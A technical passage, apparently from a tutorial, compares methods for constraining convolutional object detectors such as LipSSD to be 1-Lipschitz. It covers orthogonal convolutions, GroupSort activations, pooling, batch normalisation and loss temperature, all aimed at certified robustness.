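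This applies beyond the copying kernel. The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values. If a layer has c input and c output channels, the squared entries of M's c orthonormal rows add up to c. The full convolution repeats these rows at each of N positions, so its cN squared singular values add up to cN (ignoring the borders) and average 1. Multiplying by 1/3 reduces that average to 1/9. The layer's root-mean-square singular value is therefore 1/3 whatever its weights, so training can let some patterns through at full strength only by shrinking others further.

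The singular values of LipSSD's reshaped matrices are all close to 1, but those of most of its convolutions are not, although Lébé and colleagues write that LipSSD keeps the whole range close to 1. The first layer is an exception because it turns 3 channels into 64. Its M has 64 rows and only 27 columns, so M preserves the length of every window, and the factor of 1/3 exactly cancels the ninefold overlap except at the borders. In the deeper layers, the lost signal may explain part of LipSSD's low accuracy on clean images. SLipSSD scales the outputs of its convolutions, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant.

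### BCOP and AOC

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) introduced block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), which builds a kernel from small orthogonal convolutions. One is a 1 × 1 convolution, which multiplies the features at every position by the same orthogonal matrix. The others are 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 convolutions, which split the features at every position into two perpendicular parts, leave one part in place and shift the other by one pixel. Shifting doesn't change lengths, so each of these convolutions preserves them.

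A 3 × 3 kernel needs two horizontal pieces, two vertical pieces and one 1 × 1 piece. *Block convolution* merges them into a single kernel, which the network applies like any other. Two kernels of widths a and b merge into one of width a + b − 1, so two pieces of width 2 give a width of 3.

BCOP can represent the copying kernel without scaling it down. If one horizontal piece shifts half of the features by one pixel and the next shifts the other half, all the features have moved by one pixel. Doing the same vertically leaves a single weight of 1 per channel, in the centre of the 3 × 3 kernel.

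Li and colleagues show that the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of separate regions, and that ordinary training can't jump between them because it moves in small steps. Doubling the number of channels gets around this for the kernels that BCOP can represent. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), which proposes a rival method, points out that this doubling quadruples the number of parameters. It adds that BCOP can't represent every orthogonal convolution, and that errors in the pieces can carry over into the final kernel with no guaranteed limit on their size.

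BCOP also generally doesn't support a stride above 1. Other methods often imitate a stride of s by moving the pixels in each s × s block into separate channels, which multiplies the number of input channels by s². The time needed to make a layer orthogonal grows with the cube of the number of channels, so a stride of 2 can make this step 64 times slower.

Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) builds orthogonal convolutions, including strided ones, by merging a BCOP kernel with an RKO kernel. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) proved in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* that RKO is exactly orthogonal when the kernel is as wide as the stride. For a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 2, they merge a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel with a 2 × 2 RKO kernel with stride 2. The result is orthogonal if the number of channels between the two kernels is chosen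 correctly. For stride 1, AOC reduces to BCOP.

LipSSD uses AOC only for fc6, which is a *dilated* convolution. A dilated 3 × 3 kernel covers nine positions with gaps between them. With a dilation of 6, a common choice in SSD implementations, the positions span a 13 × 13 area. The convolution is then equivalent to dividing the feature map into 36 interleaved grids and applying an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution to each, so an orthogonal kernel stays orthogonal when dilated.

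Lébé and colleagues turned to AOC because RKO does not support dilation. This is probably a software limitation rather than a mathematical one, since a pixel also enters at most nine windows of a dilated 3 × 3 kernel, so the factor of 1/3 would still work. But AOC avoids the loss that this factor causes.

How much fc6 gains depends on how its borders are padded. The proofs for AOC assume *circular padding*, in which the left edge of the map continues at the right edge. With the more common zero padding, the layer is still 1-Lipschitz, but it loses any values it shifts past the edge. On SSD's 19 × 19 map, with a dilation of 6, all nine kernel elements fall inside the map at only 49 of the 361 positions. Boissin and colleagues warn that circular padding has to be adapted to the dilation, and Lébé and colleagues do not state which padding they use.

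### Penalty, parametrisation or optimiser

Spectral normalisation, RKO, BCOP and AOC all enforce the constraint by *parametrisation*. The optimiser adjusts free parameters, and a fixed calculation turns them into constrained weights every time the network runs. Gradients pass through this calculation, so training accounts for it. After training, one can compute the constrained weights once, store them in ordinary convolutional layers and discard the free parameters. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but needs no extra computation at inference.

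A *penalty* adds a term to the training objective that grows as the weights move away from orthogonality. Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks work this way, applying the penalty's correction after each ordinary weight update:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

With β = 0.5, this is exactly one Björck iteration. In practice, Parseval networks use values such as 0.0003, at which 50 corrections move a singular value of 0.5 only to about 0.506. If the ordinary updates move the singular values away from 1, the weights can stay far from orthogonal. Anil, Lucas and Grosse saw this when they trained Parseval networks on handwritten digits, although the penalty still had a useful effect. A penalty alone therefore doesn't guarantee a bound in advance, and finding one requires measuring the trained layers.

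The third option is to build the constraint into the optimiser, so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. For example, one angle determines each 2 × 2 rotation matrix, so these matrices form a closed curve, like a circle. An ordinary gradient step leaves the curve in a straight line. The constrained optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the curve, then moves along the curve by changing the angle. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for k × k convolution kernels, so for now this approach works only with plain matrices.

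### Other constructions

**AOL** (almost-orthogonal layers) keeps a layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without power iteration or Björck iteration. It divides each column of weights by the square root of the column's total overlap with all columns, including itself. In the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), each column has an overlap of 5 with itself and 4 with the other, so AOL divides both by √9 = 3, which happens to be the spectral norm. If the columns are perpendicular, AOL only scales them to length 1, and the matrix becomes orthogonal. Otherwise, it can shrink the layer more than necessary. The convolutional version compares the kernel with shifted copies of itself, and it leaves the copying kernel unchanged. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) report that training brings the weights close to orthogonality and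 that AOL's image classification results match those of most other methods.

**SOC** (skew orthogonal convolution) uses the fact that the exponential of a matrix A is orthogonal if Aᵀ = −A. It approximates the exponential by the first terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, and each further term requires another convolution. Cutting off the series can push the layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. For a rotation by one radian, stopping at A² stretches every vector by 12%, while stopping at A⁵ stretches it by only 0.1%. Brau and colleagues note that SOC's result can't be stored as a kernel, so the trained network has to repeat all the convolutions for every image. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) sped up the gradient calculation, which cut the training time per epoch from 156 to 106 seconds for a network with 41 SOC layers but did not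 reduce the computation at inference.

**Cayley** layers transform the feature map into spatial frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. They make each matrix orthogonal with a formula that involves a matrix inverse, then transform the result back. The resulting layer is exactly orthogonal, but its kernel is as large as the feature map. For a 38 × 38 map with 512 channels, storing the finished matrices would take about 1.6 GB for one layer, compared with about 9 MB for a 3 × 3 kernel. Even with the matrices stored, the network would need both frequency transforms for every image. **BRO** (2025) also works on each frequency separately. It reverses the sign of the part of the features that lies in a learned subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Its formula inverts a matrix only as large as the dimension of this subspace, which can be much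 smaller than the number of channels.

**SLL**, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), combines the convolution and the activation in one residual layer. It scales the second term of the residual sum so that the layer's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1. In one dimension, with a weight of 1, the layer computes x − 2·max(0, x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The basic layer keeps the number of channels fixed, so a chain such as VGG16 would need other layers wherever that number changes. Boissin and colleagues combine SLL with AOC to allow such changes.

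**LipNeXt** (2026) uses optimiser updates that keep its weights orthogonal. No such update exists for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt doesn't learn any. Each layer multiplies the features by an orthogonal matrix, shifts them in a fixed pattern, and multiplies them by the transposed matrix. BCOP's small pieces can be written in the same form. LipNeXt's weights are already orthogonal, so they need no conversion for inference. Its developers scaled it to billions of parameters, partly by using low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that with such arithmetic, the bound depends on rounding errors throughout the calculation.

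The figures in the table are from Boissin and colleagues, who compared four methods with ordinary convolutions in a ResNet-34, using batches of 128 images of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Method | Singular values | Training time | Training memory | Stored weights at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Largest about 1, others smaller | Not measured | Not measured | Ordinary kernel |
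| RKO | At most 1, typically about 1/3 for 3 × 3 kernels | Not measured | Not measured | Ordinary kernel |
| BCOP | All about 1 | 2.85× | 1.84× | Ordinary kernel |
| AOC | All about 1 | 1.75× | 1.15× | Ordinary kernel |
| AOL | At most 1, close to 1 after training | Not measured | Not measured | Ordinary kernel |
| SOC | All about 1, depending on the number of terms | 4.86× | 2.73× | None; inference takes 8.55× as long |
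| Cayley | All 1 | 4.27× | 4.07× | One matrix per frequency; inference takes 4.94× as long |
| BRO | All 1 | Not measured | Not measured | One matrix per frequency |
| SLL | At most 1 for the layer and its activation | Not measured | Not measured | Kernel and scaling factors |
| LipNeXt | All 1, apart from rounding | Not measured | Not measured | Orthogonal matrices |

AOC adds proportionally less training time as batches grow, because the network constructs each kernel once per training step, however many images it processes. With batches of 512, training with AOC took 1.13 times as long as with ordinary convolutions, while training with BCOP took 2.03 times as long. Larger images should help in the same way. Detectors often use small batches of large images, so these figures are only a rough guide to the slowdown for SSD.

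### Which layer to choose

Researchers usually compare these layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. For a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), Boissin and colleagues list 58.2% for the original BCOP network, 61.4% for Cayley, 62.7% for SOC, 64.0% for AOL and 65.8% for the largest SLL network. Their own AOC network reached 64.3%.

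These numbers are less useful for comparing layer types than they seem. The BCOP network had 2.6 million parameters and the SLL network 236 million. AOC uses the same kind of kernel as BCOP when the stride is 1, and Boissin and colleagues attribute its six-point lead mainly to its larger network, which has 41.3 million parameters. With additional training data and a different training recipe, AOC reached 75.0%. Singla and Feizi raised a network with six SOC layers from 60.1% to 67.1% by changing its final layers, its pooling and its gradient calculation. Each of these changes made more difference than most switches between layer types.

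AOC also shows that orthogonal layers do not make a network robust by themselves. A small AOC network that Boissin and colleagues trained for accuracy classified 91.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 0%. On ImageNet, training for accuracy gave 68.2% accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, while training for robustness gave 42.1% and 26.3%.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) systematically compares the layers available at the time on training time, memory, accuracy and certified robustness. According to Brau and colleagues, it showed that residual layers such as SLL perform better. This is a reason to consider them for a detector, though SSD's backbone would have to change. The comparison predates AOC, BRO and LipNeXt. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues decline to rank the methods because the best choice depends on the architecture,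 the computing budget and the radius to be certified.

No one has published such a comparison for detectors. For an SSD-style detector, the most practical methods are those that end in an ordinary kernel (RKO, AOL, BCOP and AOC), because they add nothing to the time per image and work at any resolution. AOC is the natural one to try first, since it preserves the signal, supports strides and dilation, and trains faster than BCOP. Lébé and colleagues already use its software library for fc6, so replacing RKO with AOC throughout LipSSD would be an easy experiment. It would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to the factor of 1/3 and how much to the Lipschitz constraint itself. The change might also make the detector easier to attack, because the actual sensitivity of the class scores could then come closer to the bound.

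## Replacing activations, pooling and normalisation

The bound also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the activation, pooling and normalisation layers between a detector's convolutions. ReLU and most pooling layers already have a constant of 1, so they don't loosen the bound, but LipSSD replaces them because they discard part of the signal that orthogonal convolutions preserve. Batch normalisation is a problem because its constant depends on the training data.

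### What ReLU loses

ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so a unit whose input was negative passes no gradient back. If the gradient has equal entries for all of a layer's units and half of the units are at 0, its length is multiplied by √(1/2), or about 0.71. Ten such layers reduce it to 1/32 of its original length. A network with constrained weights can't make up for this by using larger weights, as ordinary networks can.

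The absolute value is a simple example of this drawback. The small ReLU network described earlier computes it with two weight layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of √2. Dividing both layers by √2 makes them 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has half the correct slope.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse study feedforward networks whose weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, elementwise and nondecreasing, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are. They prove that if such a network has a single output and a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, it is linear, whichever weights within that bound it uses. With ReLU, the gradient keeps its full norm only where every unit that affects the output is positive, and there ReLU returns its input unchanged.

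The same conflict appears in networks that don't need a slope of 1 everywhere. Anil, Lucas and Grosse trained two handwritten-digit classifiers with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10. On the training images, the ReLU network's measured constant was closer to 8, while the GroupSort network's was much nearer 10. Tighter constraints also made more ReLU units positive most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% were positive for every image and so added no nonlinearity.

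### GroupSort

GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group in ascending order. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. MaxMin turns the vector (3, −1, −4, 1) into (−1, 3, −4, 1), swapping the first pair and leaving the second, which is already in order. ReLU turns the same vector into (3, 0, 0, 1).

For this input, GroupSort does the same as multiplying by the matrix

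(0 1 0 0)
(1 0 0 0)
(0 0 1 0)
(0 0 0 1).

This is a *permutation matrix*, which only reorders values, so the output has the same Euclidean length as the input: √(9 + 1 + 16 + 1), or about 5.2. ReLU's output has a length of √10, or about 3.2. In the backward pass, GroupSort returns each entry of the gradient to the position its value came from. A gradient (a, b, c, d) becomes (b, a, c, d) and keeps its length, whereas ReLU returns (a, 0, 0, d).

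Preserving length doesn't by itself make GroupSort 1-Lipschitz, because two inputs may need different permutations. For any two vectors x and y,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y.

GroupSort only reorders the values within each group, so it leaves a vector's length unchanged. Sorting two vectors x and y also can't lower their dot product x·y, which is largest when the values in each group have the same order in both vectors. The distance between the vectors therefore never grows, but it can shrink. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (0, 1). A linear map that preserves length can't send different inputs to the same output, so GroupSort is nonlinear.

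The absolute value requires folding. A first layer can map x to (x, −x)/√2, which MaxMin sorts into (−|x|, |x|)/√2. A last layer with weights (−1, 1)/√2 then returns exactly |x|. Both weight layers have a spectral norm of 1.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse also tested activations on a more practical task. Three-layer networks had to find a 1-Lipschitz function whose average output differs as much as possible between real handwritten digits and computer-generated ones. A larger difference means the network makes better use of the sensitivity it is allowed.

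| Weight constraint | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Björck orthogonalisation | 1.40 | 2.16 |

Changing only the activation or only the weight constraint widened the gap by less than half, while changing both more than doubled it. An orthogonal layer is less useful if the next activation removes part of the signal, and an activation that preserves the signal is less useful if the weight layers shrink it.

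Larger groups can do better still. With Björck orthogonalisation, groups of four reached 2.31. In another test, where a perfect score is 1, networks had to reproduce a cone with 512 input dimensions. With seven layers, ReLU scored 0.49, MaxMin 0.88 and a version that sorts the whole layer 1.00. However, networks that sort the whole layer are often harder to train, and MaxMin networks can represent the same functions if they have enough layers.

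In a convolutional network, the natural choice is to group channels at the same position, so the number of channels must be a multiple of the group size. SSD's backbone has an even number of channels in every layer after the input, so MaxMin can be used without other changes. Lébé and colleagues don't state LipSSD's group size or report a version with ReLU, so it is unknown how much GroupSort contributes in a detector.

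### Which functions these networks can approximate

A constrained network can't approximate a function that is steeper than its constraint allows. It would be worse if it also missed some of the functions that the constraint does allow. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that a class of MaxMin networks with a single output has no such gap. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can come as close as desired to every 1-Lipschitz function. The proof has three steps:

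1. Take any two inputs and two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. Some network in the class returns both values, and a linear one is enough.
2. If two networks compute f and g, a larger network can run them side by side. A final MaxMin then gives the larger and the smaller of f(x) and g(x), so the class also contains both of these functions.
3. A variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation, shows that any class with these two properties can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

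The theorem doesn't cover LipSSD, because it assumes a different constraint on the weights. It allows the distance between inputs to be ℓ2, but after the first layer it limits the sum of absolute weights in each row, which is the matrix norm induced by ℓ∞. Running two networks side by side stacks their first weight matrices. This doesn't make any row larger, but it can raise the spectral norm from 1 to √2, so the second step of the proof fails for spectral norms. Brau and colleagues caution that the result is established for ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse leave the question open for spectral norms, though in their experiments they found no Lipschitz function that GroupSort networks with spectral-norm constraints couldn't approximate.

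The restriction to one output also matters, because SSD computes 21 class scores for every box. One could approximate each score with its own 1-Lipschitz network, but the 21 scores together could have a Lipschitz constant as large as √21, about 4.6. Anil, Lucas and Grosse extend their theorem to several outputs only for the ℓ∞ norm on both inputs and outputs. According to Brau and colleagues, the general case is unknown.

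These results might suggest that ReLU is unsuitable for Lipschitz networks, but that depends on how the layers connect. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂²,

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of W. In an ordinary residual layer, the two terms can reinforce each other. Here the subtracted term responds in the direction of the input change, so the two partly cancel. The layer multiplies the components of a small change by factors between −1 and 1, which keeps its constant at or below 1.

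Such a layer can reproduce MaxMin. With two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, it returns the larger value first and the smaller second. For the input (1, 3), Wx is √2, the subtracted term is (−2, 2), and the output is (3, 1). This is consistent with Anil, Lucas and Grosse's theorem about ReLU, which concerns plain chains of layers without residual connections.

Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. Their first theorem allows any width and depth. It requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but sets no explicit limit on the first linear layer, which makes such networks hard to implement. Earlier networks of this kind limited that layer's norm to 1, and the theorem doesn't show that they can approximate all of these functions.

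Their second theorem removes this difficulty by inserting more linear layers between the residual ones and giving explicit constraints for all of them. Each layer then needs only three more values than the input, or 270,003 for a 300 × 300 colour image, but the network's depth has no limit. Some of the inserted layers aren't 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm even though the whole network is, so multiplying the layers' constants would overestimate the network's sensitivity.

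Murari and colleagues show that a similar class of networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may not be 1-Lipschitz. None of these theorems gives the network size needed for a given task.

A detector's choice of activation therefore depends on its backbone. SSD's VGG16 backbone is a plain chain of layers, where ReLU has the limitation that Anil, Lucas and Grosse describe, so GroupSort is the better-supported choice. A backbone built from residual layers such as SLL can keep ReLU.

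### ℓ2-norm pooling and max pooling

Four of the pooling layers in SSD's backbone divide the feature map into separate 2 × 2 windows and reduce each window to one number. *Max pooling* keeps the largest value. *ℓ2-norm pooling*, which LipSSD uses for these layers, returns the length of the window:

pool(x) = √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²).

For a window with the values 1, 2, 2 and 4, the two methods compare as follows:

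| | Max pooling | ℓ2-norm pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient passed back to the four values | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) |
| Length of that gradient | 1 | 1 |

ℓ2-norm pooling divides each value by the output to get its share of the gradient. The squares of these shares add up to 1, so the gradient keeps its length, as it does with max pooling. Both methods are also 1-Lipschitz when the windows don't overlap. Gradient norm preservation is therefore no reason to prefer ℓ2-norm pooling.

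ℓ2-norm pooling has two advantages over max pooling. It preserves the length of the feature map, which max pooling usually reduces. If all four values in a window equal a, the window has length 2a, but max pooling returns a. Four max-pooling layers therefore reduce the length of a uniform map to 1/16 of its original value. ℓ2-norm pooling also gives every nonzero value in the window a share of the gradient, so training can adjust all the features that contributed.

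ℓ2-norm pooling also has a drawback that matters more after GroupSort than after ReLU. It ignores signs, so −1, −2, −2 and −4 give the same output as 1, 2, 2 and 4, whereas max pooling gives −1 and 4. After ReLU there are no negative values to confuse with positive ones, but GroupSort lets them through. No one has published a comparison of the two methods in a constrained detector.

### The overlapping max-pooling layer

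SSD's remaining pooling layer, between conv5_3 and fc6, uses 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 1. Max pooling is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm only if its windows don't overlap, although *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) describes it as 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm. Lébé and colleagues give a constant of √9 = 3 for this layer, which follows from the same count of overlapping windows as for RKO. The maximum of a window changes by no more than the largest change to any of its nine values, so its squared change is at most the sum of the squared changes in the window. Each position belongs to at most nine windows, so the ℓ2 norm of the output change is at most three times that of the input change.

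Changing a single value can reach this limit. If one value away from the border of an all-zero map rises to 0.1, the maximum of each of the nine windows containing it also rises to 0.1. The input change has a length of 0.1, and the output change has a length of √(9 × 0.01), or 0.3.

ℓ2-norm pooling with the same windows would also have a constant of 3. On a uniform map, each window away from the border returns three times the value of a single position. Replacing the layer would therefore not tighten the bound, and Lébé and colleagues keep max pooling partly to stay close to the original SSD.

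They note that the layer only rescales the global bound. The factor of 3 doesn't apply to the roughly two thirds of SSD's default boxes that come from the feature map conv4_3, which precedes the layer. A designer could divide the layer's output by 3, but this would weaken signals that the layer doesn't amplify. Removing the layer would also work, because it doesn't change the size of the map and the following convolutions would still fit. The effect on accuracy would need testing.

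### Why batch normalisation has to go

During training, batch normalisation takes each channel of a feature map, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, so one image's output depends on the other images in the batch. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds a learned shift.

After training, the layer uses stored averages instead. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama point out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) that it then only multiplies each channel by a fixed factor,

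γ / √(σ² + c),

apart from a shift that doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant. Here σ² is the channel's stored variance and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors in absolute value. With γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the factor is about 20, and two such layers can contribute a factor of 400.

Constraining the convolution before a batch normalisation layer doesn't help, because the layer cancels almost any rescaling that spectral normalisation or RKO applies. If a designer halves the convolution's weights, the standard deviation of its output falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the layer's scaling factor rises from 20 to 40, and the final output stays the same.

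After training, a network with batch normalisation still has a finite Lipschitz bound, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* describes how to calculate the bound for a convolution and the following batch normalisation together. But the designer learns its value only after training, and a Lipschitz-constrained detector needs a limit that is guaranteed beforehand. Subtracting the stored mean without dividing by the standard deviation would not raise the bound, because a fixed shift has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

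*Layer normalisation*, a common alternative, is worse in this respect. It calculates the mean and variance from the current input even after training, and Brau and colleagues note that its amplification grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. *LipsFormer* replaces it with a version that only centres the features.

Removing batch normalisation may reduce accuracy, since it helped Zhu and colleagues' SSD, which they also trained from random weights. Orthogonal convolutions can partly replace batch normalisation by keeping signals at a stable scale, but RKO's factor of 1/3 works against this.

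Lébé and colleagues also removed batch normalisation from their standard SSD, so it doesn't give that baseline an advantage over LipSSD. When they trained SSD on attacked images, the version without batch normalisation scored 64.1 mAP@50 on clean images, compared with 46.6 for the version with it. Under an attack on the class scores with ε = 5, it scored 16.8 compared with 7.5. The two versions probably also used different optimisers, so batch normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

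### Padding, dropout, sums, enlargement and concatenation

A few simple operations remain, and all have finite ℓ2 Lipschitz constants. In the table, f, g and f₁ to fₖ are parts of the network that receive the same input.

| Operation | Lipschitz constant | How to keep it at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 1 | No change needed |
| Padding that repeats values, one position wide | Up to 2 | Bound it together with the convolution |
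| Dropout at rate p, during training | Up to 1/(1 − p) | Leave it out |
| Dropout after training | 1 | No change needed |
| Sum f(x) + g(x) | At most Lip(f) + Lip(g) | Average two 1-Lipschitz parts |
| Enlargement by s in height and width | s | Divide by s |
| Concatenation of f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) | At most √(Lip(f₁)² + … + Lip(fₖ)²) | Divide by √k if every part is 1-Lipschitz |

**Padding** with zeros does not increase the length of a change. With circular padding, a value in a corner can appear four times, which gives a constant of √4 = 2. This bound is looser than necessary if an orthogonal convolution follows, because AOC's proof covers the padding and the convolution together and gives a combined constant of 1. For other convolutions, Gouk and colleagues run power iteration with the actual convolution and its transpose instead of a reshaped kernel, so the estimate accounts for padding and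 stride.

**Dropout** sets randomly chosen values to 0 during training. Most implementations multiply the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged, so a rate of 0.5 can double a change in the layer's input. Dropout does nothing after training, but it can still influence the weights that the network learns. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that more dropout lowered the measured sensitivity of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. That measurement is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the network's sensitivity. A network with constrained layers doesn't need dropout for this purpose, and Liu and colleagues had already removed VGG16's dropout layers when they built SSD.

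A sum reaches its Lipschitz bound when both terms change in the same direction. If f(x) = x, the residual sum x + f(x) equals 2x and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. If f(x) = −x, the sum is always 0, but the general bound is still 2 because Gouk and colleagues derive it from the triangle inequality, which doesn't account for cancellation. Averaging x and f(x) brings the bound back to 1, but it weakens the signal when the two point in different directions. If they are perpendicular and equally long, their average is 71% as long as either one. The residual layers that Murari and colleagues study don't need this rescaling because their form guarantees that the output can't change by more than the input.

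**Enlargement** by copying turns each value into s² equal values, which multiplies the length of every change by s. Dividing by s therefore restores the original length exactly, unlike RKO's correction factor. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, also has a Lipschitz constant of 2 when it doubles the height and width in the usual way. It reaches this value on a uniform map, where four times as many positions carry the same value.

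In the three-level feature pyramid described earlier, simply enlarging and adding the maps gave bounds of 1, 3 and 7. Halving the values of each enlarged map reduces the bounds to 1, 2 and 3. Also averaging the maps instead of adding them keeps all three bounds at 1, but the coarse map then contributes less at each finer level.

**Concatenation** places feature maps side by side, so the squared norms of their changes add up. Four 1-Lipschitz branches with the same input can double a change, because √4 = 2. If each branch receives a separate part of the input, the constant is the largest of the branches' constants. A module that splits its channels in half, sends one half through a 1-Lipschitz convolution and rejoins the halves therefore has a constant of 1. The modules in recent YOLO versions can exceed this when they join several intermediate results that come from the same channels.

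## Training the constrained detector

SSD learns its class scores with *cross-entropy*, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. The loss approaches 0 only as that confidence approaches 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the correct class's score and the others. An ordinary network can always widen this gap by enlarging its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network soon reaches a limit on how wide the gap can be.

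Suppose a car covers 20 × 20 pixels and differs from the road by 0.05 in each colour channel. Erasing it changes the image by √1,200 × 0.05, or about 1.73. If the detector has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its list of scores can change by at most the same amount. The difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much, or 2.45, because one can rise while the other falls. If "car" leads with the car present by as much as "background" leads with it erased, each lead can be at most 1.22. That lead gives a confidence of only 0.77 between the two classes, and training keeps pushing for a larger lead than the network can produce.

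### Why the loss affects accuracy

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz classifiers is partly due to the usual form of cross-entropy, and not to the constraint itself. Rescaling a network's scores doesn't change the top class, so dividing them by the network's Lipschitz constant gives an equally accurate 1-Lipschitz function. They also prove that if two classes always stay some minimum distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz function can separate them without error. In an experiment, they gave the images of the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 random labels, which a network could only memorise, and a 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on them.

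Training with cross-entropy can keep increasing a classifier's Lipschitz constant after it labels every input correctly. Béthune and colleagues give an example with two inputs, −1 and 1, that have opposite labels. With the score Wx, the loss is log(1 + e^(−W)), which is 0.31 for W = 1 and 0.007 for W = 5, and never reaches 0. Any positive W labels both inputs correctly, but ordinary training keeps increasing it. In general, driving an unconstrained network's loss towards 0 makes its Lipschitz constant grow without limit. In one classifier of handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

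Under a 1-Lipschitz constraint, W stops at 1 and the loss stays at 0.31. The network classifies both inputs correctly, but someone watching the training curve could easily conclude that it is too weak. After tuning the loss, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network that had no batch normalisation, residual connections or dropout.

This argument concerns classification, so it applies to a detector's class scores. It doesn't cover the box coordinates, because predicting them is regression, for which Béthune and colleagues concede that constrained networks are less expressive. Dividing the class scores by L flattens the confidences, which SSD uses to threshold and rank boxes, but multiplying the scores by L again just before the softmax restores the original detections exactly.

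Even when an accurate 1-Lipschitz function exists, training may not find it. Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is closer to detection than to whole-image classification. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained a constrained network on street scenes with a loss tuned for accuracy. It labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the unconstrained version, but its mean IoU over the classes was 51.8, compared with 64.6. Tuning the loss therefore did not close the gap on this task.

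### The temperature

The adjusted loss for an image x with correct class y is

(1/τ) · CE(τf(x), y),

where CE is cross-entropy, f(x) are the scores and τ is a positive number called the *temperature*. Ordinary cross-entropy has τ = 1. Suppose a box that covers a car has a score of 0.8 for "car" and 0.3 for "background", so the correct class has a lead of m = 0.5. With two classes, the loss is

(1/τ) · log(1 + e^(−τm)),

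and its gradient with respect to the lead is −1/(1 + e^(τm)). The size of this gradient measures how strongly training pushes the lead up. For m = 0.5, it is 0.38 at τ = 1 and 0.007 at τ = 10. At the higher temperature, training treats the box as almost finished.

| Lead of the correct class | Gradient size at τ = 1 | Gradient size at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
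| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Almost 0 |

The gradient falls below 0.01 once the lead reaches 4.6 at τ = 1, or 0.46 at τ = 10. In a 1-Lipschitz network, it takes a perturbation of at least 4.6/√2, or about 3.25, to overturn a lead of 4.6, while a perturbation of 0.33 may be enough to overturn a lead of 0.46. A low temperature therefore favours robustness, and a high one concentrates training on the boxes that are still wrong or nearly wrong.

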